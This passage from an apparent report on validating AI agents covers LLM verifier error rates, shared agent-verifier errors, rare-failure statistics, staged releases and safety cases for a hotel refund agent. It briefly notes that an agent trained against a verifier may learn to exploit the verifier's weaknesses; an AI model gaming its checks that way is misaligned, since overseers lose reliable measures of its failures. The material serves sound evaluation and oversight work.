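A verifier can even rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two LLM judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

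That judge was much worse at grading Gemma, with 1 − r − a at 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead. The judge graded single answers rather than agent attempts, but the arithmetic is the same. Fiedler recommends publishing both error rates for every model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates differ between models. However, a small difference in error rates doesn't prove that a comparison is safe. On mathematics questions, where the models were practically tied, the judge's error rates for the two models didn't clearly differ, yet the shared correction still produced an 8.9-point gap with high confidence.

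### Shared errors and training against the verifier

An agent and a verifier built on similar models may misunderstand a task in the same way. In Gehrmann's test of news summaries, the two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have agreed only about 60% of the time. How often each model matched the human labels implies that when one was wrong, the other was also wrong in roughly four cases out of five. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

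A developer can test for shared errors by measuring the false acceptance rate separately for agents built on the verifier's own model family and for other agents. Human labels reveal shared errors only if the labellers check the evidence. One labeller in Rosset and colleagues' work passed an answer about the services at UPS parcel locations because the services sounded normal for UPS, although no screenshot showed them. A language model could easily make the same assumption.

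Training against a verifier also makes its measured error rates out of date. The agent may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses, but the rates can change even if it doesn't. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are wrong and the verifier accepts ten of those, a false acceptance rate of 20%. Training then removes 30 of the 40 mistakes that the verifier catches and none of the ten it misses. The agent now gets only 20 of 100 attempts wrong, but the verifier accepts ten of those, so its false acceptance rate has risen to 50%. To detect this change, the developer needs new labels for the trained agent's attempts.

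### Tasks too long to label reliably

People may not be able to tell whether an agent succeeded at a task with hundreds of steps, but breaking the judgement into parts can help. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged long tasks involving several computer applications by marking each item on a list of criteria as passed or failed and citing the steps that supported each label. A second person labelled 30% of the attempts by three of the agents, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on whether the whole task succeeded, measured by kappa, was between 0.77 and 0.88, depending on the agent. This shows that people can apply a given list consistently, but the list may leave out something the user cares about.

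For some tasks even experts can't establish the right answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) proposes ranking models by the results of adversarial exchanges. A ranking can help a company choose between agents, but it doesn't give a false acceptance rate. One partial substitute is to plant known faults in attempts that people are confident are correct and count how many the verifier catches. Planted faults may be easier to notice than an agent's own mistakes, so the result is probably too favourable.

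### How far LLM-as-a-Verifier has been tested

LLM-as-a-Verifier, published in July 2026, works well on benchmarks but lacks much of this evidence. Kwok and colleagues use the model's probabilities for all 20 possible scores, repeat the evaluation, and average over three criteria: whether the attempt meets the specification, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs show signs of failure.

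The verifier's main use is choosing the best of several attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of tasks on a single attempt. Choosing from five attempts with the verifier raised this to 86.5%, while a perfect verifier would have reached 92.1%. This is more than a third of the possible gain, but on 89 tasks it is only about three more solved. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing from one attempt by each of three models gave 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone and 84.4% for a perfect choice.

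With all three criteria, the verifier scored the successful attempt above the failed one in 78.3% of pairs. This figure can't be converted into a and r. A verifier might give a success 0.9 and a failure 0.8 on an easy task, but 0.6 and 0.5 on a hard one. It would rank both pairs correctly, but no single passing score would separate the successes from the failures.

Repeating an evaluation also helps only a little. Going from one evaluation to 16 raised the share of correct rankings from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging removes random errors, so most of the remaining mistakes must recur each time.

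| Test | Evidence for LLM-as-a-Verifier |
|---|---|
| Both error rates | Not measured, only rankings of pairs |
| Careful human labels | Only for videos of robots; the coding results rely on the benchmarks' own tests |
| Several agents and harnesses | Gains in three harnesses, each with a different model |
| Errors shared with the agent | Not measured separately for related and unrelated models |
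| Agents trained against it | A mathematics model and a robot controller improved, but there was no new check of the verifier afterwards |
| Production attempts | None |

It therefore passes one of the six tests reasonably well. The gains in three harnesses suggest that it doesn't depend on the format of one harness, but the model and harness changed together, so it's impossible to separate their effects. This is decent evidence for using the verifier to choose among attempts at coding tasks, but not enough for a company to let it decide alone whether a refund was correct, or to train an office agent against it without further checks.

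### A validation protocol

Suppose a developer wants to use one verifier to train small, medium and large versions of a hotel support agent and to monitor the version in production. A sound validation could go as follows.

1. Write down what counts as success, including what the agent tells the guest and any changes nobody asked for. Then fix the verifier's model, prompt and passing score.
2. Collect attempts from all three sizes and from an agent built on another model family. Run them in the production harness, on tasks that played no part in building the verifier. Add a random sample of production attempts, including ones that drew no complaint, with enough of the database's history for a reviewer to see what changed.
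3. Have people label the attempts blind. Label at least 30% twice, send disagreements to another reviewer, and report kappa for each group.
4. Set the sample size by the number of failures. If the three versions succeed on 50%, 75% and 90% of attempts and the production agent on 90%, finding 62 failures in each of these four groups takes about 1,600 reviews and gives margins of 10 points when a is 20%. Margins of 5 points would take about 6,400. The agent from another family adds to both totals.
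5. Compare a and r between groups before combining any labels. With 246 failures in each of two groups, false acceptance rates of 20% and 30% would be just far enough apart to distinguish reliably. If the rates differ, use separate ones.
6. Train one version against the verifier for a short run, then label a fresh sample of its attempts. If the false acceptance rate has risen, read the wrongly accepted attempts for a common pattern before training for longer.
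7. In production, label a new random sample each month and after any change to the model, harness or verifier. With 200 labels, a 90% success rate and the verifier's help, prediction-powered inference gives a margin of about 3 points. That is enough to notice a substantial decline, though far too few to rule out rare but serious failures.

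## How much evidence rules out rare failures in deployment

A hotel that audits 200 of its agent's conversations and finds no serious mistakes can't rule out rare ones. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one of every 67 conversations has a 5% chance of making none in a sample of 200.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails seriously with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

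$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a system completes n independent attempts without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to 4.74/n, so the same demonstration would then take about 47,000 attempts in total, with no second failure.

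An agent that only just meets the target, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 30,000 attempts without a failure. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance. At 1,000 conversations a day, an agent that only just meets the target will still have a serious failure about every ten days.

Only attempts that have been checked count as evidence. If people audit 2% of 30,000 conversations and find no failures in those 600, they have shown only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 200.

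### When the assumptions fail

If a verifier checks the attempts and detects only 80% of failures, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), and the company needs 37,500 clean attempts. The 80% is also an estimate, and if it comes from 62 labelled failures, the true figure could be about 70%, which would raise the requirement to about 43,000. A verifier can also catch 80% of failures overall and still miss every case of one kind, such as a misleading final message. No number of clean attempts would then bound the rate of that kind of failure. False alarms add work too, because if a verifier rejects 5% of correct attempts, somebody has to read about 1,500 of every 30,000 to confirm that nothing went wrong.

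Repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. With m attempts per task and a correlation of ρ between them, a common approximation for the number of independent attempts they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With 20 attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, 30,000 attempts count as about 2,900 independent ones, so seeing no failures shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 950. At the same correlation, the 10,140 attempts in Thinkingbox would count as about 970, so a perfect score would show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. New tasks therefore add much more evidence than repeated attempts. These estimates are rough for rare failures because the formula was designed for averages.

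*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found that an assessor who doubts that tests are independent can eventually lose confidence in a claimed bound on failure probability as clean tests accumulate. This is probably because a very long clean run also suggests that the tests are repeating each other. The problem disappears if the assessor believes the software might have no faults at all, which is plausible for a simple reactor protection system but hardly for a language-model agent.

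The last assumption is that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that a change to a system's design, operation or surroundings can invalidate old safety evidence without anyone noticing. At 1,000 conversations a day, an agent needs a month to reach 30,000, so a company that edits its prompt every two weeks never reaches that number with a single version. Cursor's training cycle for Composer takes five hours, so testing each version this thoroughly would require checking 6,000 requests an hour.

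When conditions change, a company can give old evidence some weight instead of discarding it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) presents a method for doing this with self-driving cars, for example when a car tested in autumn and winter is then driven in spring and summer. The method lets the company assume that the new conditions are at least as safe as the old ones. This assumption is risky for agents because a newer model can be less consistent than an older one, as GPT-5.6-sol was on Thinkingbox. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* keeps old models running beside new ones because upgrades can break its agents' workflows.

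### What self-driving cars have shown

The best-known application of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study. Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

| US human drivers, per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
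| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

All the figures use 95% confidence, and the last column also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before release, and recommended pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in. Testimony published by RAND (2018) proposed gradually expanding the cars' use as they meet stricter safety criteria.

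Waymo's driverless service has since grown in roughly this gradual way. Its cars drove about 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, and by June 2026 they had driven a total of 271.3 million across five areas. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, or about 3 crashes instead of an expected 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes involving any injury.

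These results are clear partly because the difference is much larger than 20%, and partly because serious-injury crashes are much more common than deaths. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in its areas is about 21 crashes with a serious injury or death per 100 million miles, while Kalra and Paddock's national figure is 1.09 deaths over the same distance. Waymo still considers its mileage too low to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone, so that part of the 2016 argument has held up. Most of the evidence on injuries came after the cars were already carrying passengers.

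Waymo's totals combine many software versions, so they are better evidence about its overall record than about its latest release. For each new release, the company relies on separate tests and a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

In an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Self-driving companies must report minor contacts that ordinary drivers ignore, so the researchers read the reports and counted only crashes for which a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles from several companies, 22% qualified, even counting the doubtful cases. By this definition, Waymo's driverless cars had a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The comparison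 covered about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate rates for other companies because those companies published little or no mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident counts can reveal safety problems, but comparing systems requires knowing how often an incident could have occurred. A company that reports three harmful agent errors should therefore also report how many tasks the agent attempted and how many of those tasks anyone checked.

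### How much earlier confidence helps

The rule of three leaves out everything known about a system before testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) responds to the RAND study using conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, and the method assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it.

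Suppose the assessor starts with confidence θ that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable case is a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 with probability θ, and otherwise a rate just above 1 in 10,000. After n clean attempts, the assessor's confidence is

$$\frac{\theta e^{-n/100{,}000}}{\theta e^{-n/100{,}000} + (1-\theta)e^{-n/10{,}000}}.$$

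An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs about 8,300 attempts without a failure to reach 95%, and one who starts with 80% needs about 17,300. Starting with 50% requires about 32,700, slightly more than the rule of three requires, so weak prior confidence does not reduce the testing needed.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that fairly high prior confidence could make the amount of testing needed for self-driving cars feasible. That confidence is hard to justify. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list, a safety researcher argues that it's unrealistic to assume we know nothing about a car's safety before testing, because nobody would build one without many precautions, but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. For an agent, a benchmark with a few hundred tasks can't justify 80% prior confidence in a failure rate of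 1 in 100,000, but software that prevents the harmful action altogether might.

### Gathering evidence while limiting harm

The safest first test is to replay past cases. A company can restore the database to its state before an old request, let the agent handle the request in a sandbox, and compare the result with what staff did. Waymo similarly reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

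Replay becomes less reliable once the agent acts differently from the staff in the record. If it asks a question that staff never asked, somebody has to invent the customer's answer. Staff may also have acted on information that nobody wrote down, such as something said in a phone call. Rawat explains that judging a new policy from another policy's records requires assumptions about how the original decisions were made, and unrecorded information can violate those assumptions.

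In shadow running, the agent proposes actions for live requests but staff do the work, so the company can test the agent without letting it change anything. This works best for the agent's first decision. After that, the conversation follows the staff member's choices, so the company doesn't learn how the agent would have recovered from its own mistake.

Human approval creates a similar gap in the evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can make a car brake. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, that doesn't prove braking was necessary, so an assessor has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Likewise, when a manager refuses an agent's proposed refund, someone still has to decide whether the refund would have been wrong.

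Salako and Muhammad also show that records listing failures without their type can make a system look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A hotel should therefore log unnecessary refusals separately from unauthorised changes.

A small release limits the damage an agent can do by letting it act on only a few cases. After n attempts without a failure, the rule of three implies at most 3m/n expected failures in the next m attempts. If each stage doubles the total number of attempts, the agent goes from 1,000 to more than 30,000 in five stages, with up to three expected failures in each. If each stage increases the total by only 10%, the limit falls to 0.3 expected failures per stage, but the same growth takes 36 stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a more formal version for cars, called confidence bootstrapping, which uses each period of safe driving to support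 a prediction about the next.

During each stage, people should also audit a random sample of conversations, because complaints alone would miss a guest who received an undeserved refund.

The company should decide in advance when to stop the release. If the target failure rate is 1 in 10,000, an agent that just meets it has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts and a 0.5% chance of two or more. One failure could reasonably trigger a pause and an investigation, and two could trigger a return to the previous version. A severe failure should stop the release immediately. Returning to the previous version doesn't recover money the agent has already paid out.

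The company also can't simply restart the count after each failure. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-attempt test each time, so it would probably pass at least once in 14 tries. Testers of reactor protection systems take the system offline after a failure and fix it before beginning a new series of tests.

### How companies limit and check their agents

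*Measuring Agents in Production* is the most detailed study of current practice. It draws on 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use, and on 20 interviews covering 14 production systems and six pilots. Of the 60 respondents with deployed agents who answered the question about steps, 47% said their agents took fewer than five steps before a person had to intervene. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance.

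The interviewed teams also restrict what an agent can access or change. One agent investigates software incidents and writes reports but cannot change the live system. Others make changes in a sandbox, where fixed rules check the result before it goes live. Some agents have only the access rights of the employee using them. Just over half of the surveyed agents serve a company's own staff, who can often spot an error before it reaches a customer.

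Teams rely heavily on people to check their agents. Among 31 respondents, 74% used human review and 52% used a language model as a judge, and many used both. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also used human review. Two teams send low-confidence answers to experts and audit a random share of the high-confidence ones. Feedback can still arrive late. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is delayed or the company loses money.

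The 74% is based on 31 answers, so its margin of error is about 15 points. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The study is therefore more useful for its examples of controls than for estimating how common each one is.

Limits like these reduce the amount of testing needed. If an agent can refund at most $50 and makes a wrongful refund in 1 of 1,000 conversations, the expected loss is at most five cents per conversation. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes about 3,000 test conversations with no wrongful refunds. If the agent could refund up to $5,000, the same limit on expected loss would require a rate of 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take about 300,000 such conversations.

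### Failure targets from other industries

Engineers in other fields set targets according to the harm a failure could cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For safety integrity level 4, the strictest level in a widely used industrial standard, it gives a limit of 1 in 100,000, while *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* uses 1 in 10,000. The standard's range for safety functions needed only occasionally runs from 1 in 100,000 to an upper limit of 1 in 10,000.

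| Target | Failure-free evidence needed under the rule of three |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 uses | 30,000 uses |
| 1 in 100,000 uses | 300,000 uses |
| 1 in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

One aircraft would need more than 340,000 years to fly 3 billion hours. Manufacturers therefore can't use test flights to show that an aircraft meets the aviation target, and have to rely largely on backup systems, analysis of possible faults and strict control of design changes.

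The main objection to using these targets for agents is that they suit systems with fixed behaviour. A reactor protection system has a narrow job, and its engineers can define a dangerous failure precisely. An agent receives open-ended requests, may answer the same request differently each time, and may depend on a model that its provider replaces within months. A figure such as 1 in 100,000 means little if nobody can say which requests it covers.

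This is a good objection to borrowing the numbers, but it still makes sense to match the target to the harm. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 rates a hazard by how severe it is, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether someone can control it. A hotel could likewise rate a wrong room note as minor and easy to fix, and sending a guest's address to a stranger as serious and impossible to undo. Car standards have also begun to address systems that cause harm without any broken part. Salako and Muhammad list ISO 21448, for failures caused by inadequate capabilities, and ISO/PAS 8800, for safety-related AI in vehicles.

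### Building a safety argument

A safety case for a hotel agent could start with a specific claim, for example that wrongful refunds go through in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Suppose the agent can propose refunds of up to $200 and staff must approve each one.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | When to collect new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed $200 or skip approval | Tests of the permission software | The permission software changes |
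| The agent rarely proposes a wrongful refund | 12,000 attempts on different tasks, with none detected | The model, harness or workload changes |
| The verifier detects at least 70% of wrongful proposals | Human labels of this agent's attempts | The agent or verifier changes |
| Staff stop at least 80% of wrongful proposals | Wrongful proposals planted among real ones | Staffing, workload or the agent's explanations change |

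The verifier detects 70% of wrongful proposals and found none in 12,000 attempts, so the upper bound on their rate is 3/(0.7 × 12,000), or 1 in 2,800. If staff stop 80% of them, at most 1 in 14,000 conversations ends in a wrongful refund, which meets the target.

The result is less certain than it looks. If each of the three estimates is a 95% bound, the confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. If staff stop only 60% of the agent's real mistakes, the bound becomes 1 in 7,000 and the claim fails. Salako and Muhammad describe Assurance 2.0, an approach in which developers explicitly state possible objections like these, called "defeaters", and answer them in the argument.

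The table also helps the company decide what to retest. If the company switches to a new model, the tests of the $200 limit remain valid, but it has to repeat the agent's attempts and measure the verifier again. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) applies the same rule to successive versions of a robot, allowing safety evidence to be reused only while its assumptions and statistical bounds still hold.

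Results from live use should then feed back into the safety argument. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that uses machine-learned vision while taxiing, with a safeguard meant to switch the vision system off when it goes wrong. The safeguard failed in 8 of 32 test runs. In operation, it has to work in at least 8 of 10 uses to confirm the expected performance. Ten uses are weak evidence, because a safeguard that works only 60% of the time would meet that threshold about one time in six.

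The same work recommends keeping the original measure of failure even if the operator later loosens the safeguard. If the hotel raises its refund limit from $200 to $500, it should still count every refund above $200 as a breach of the original limit. Otherwise, recorded breaches could fall while the agent gives away more money.
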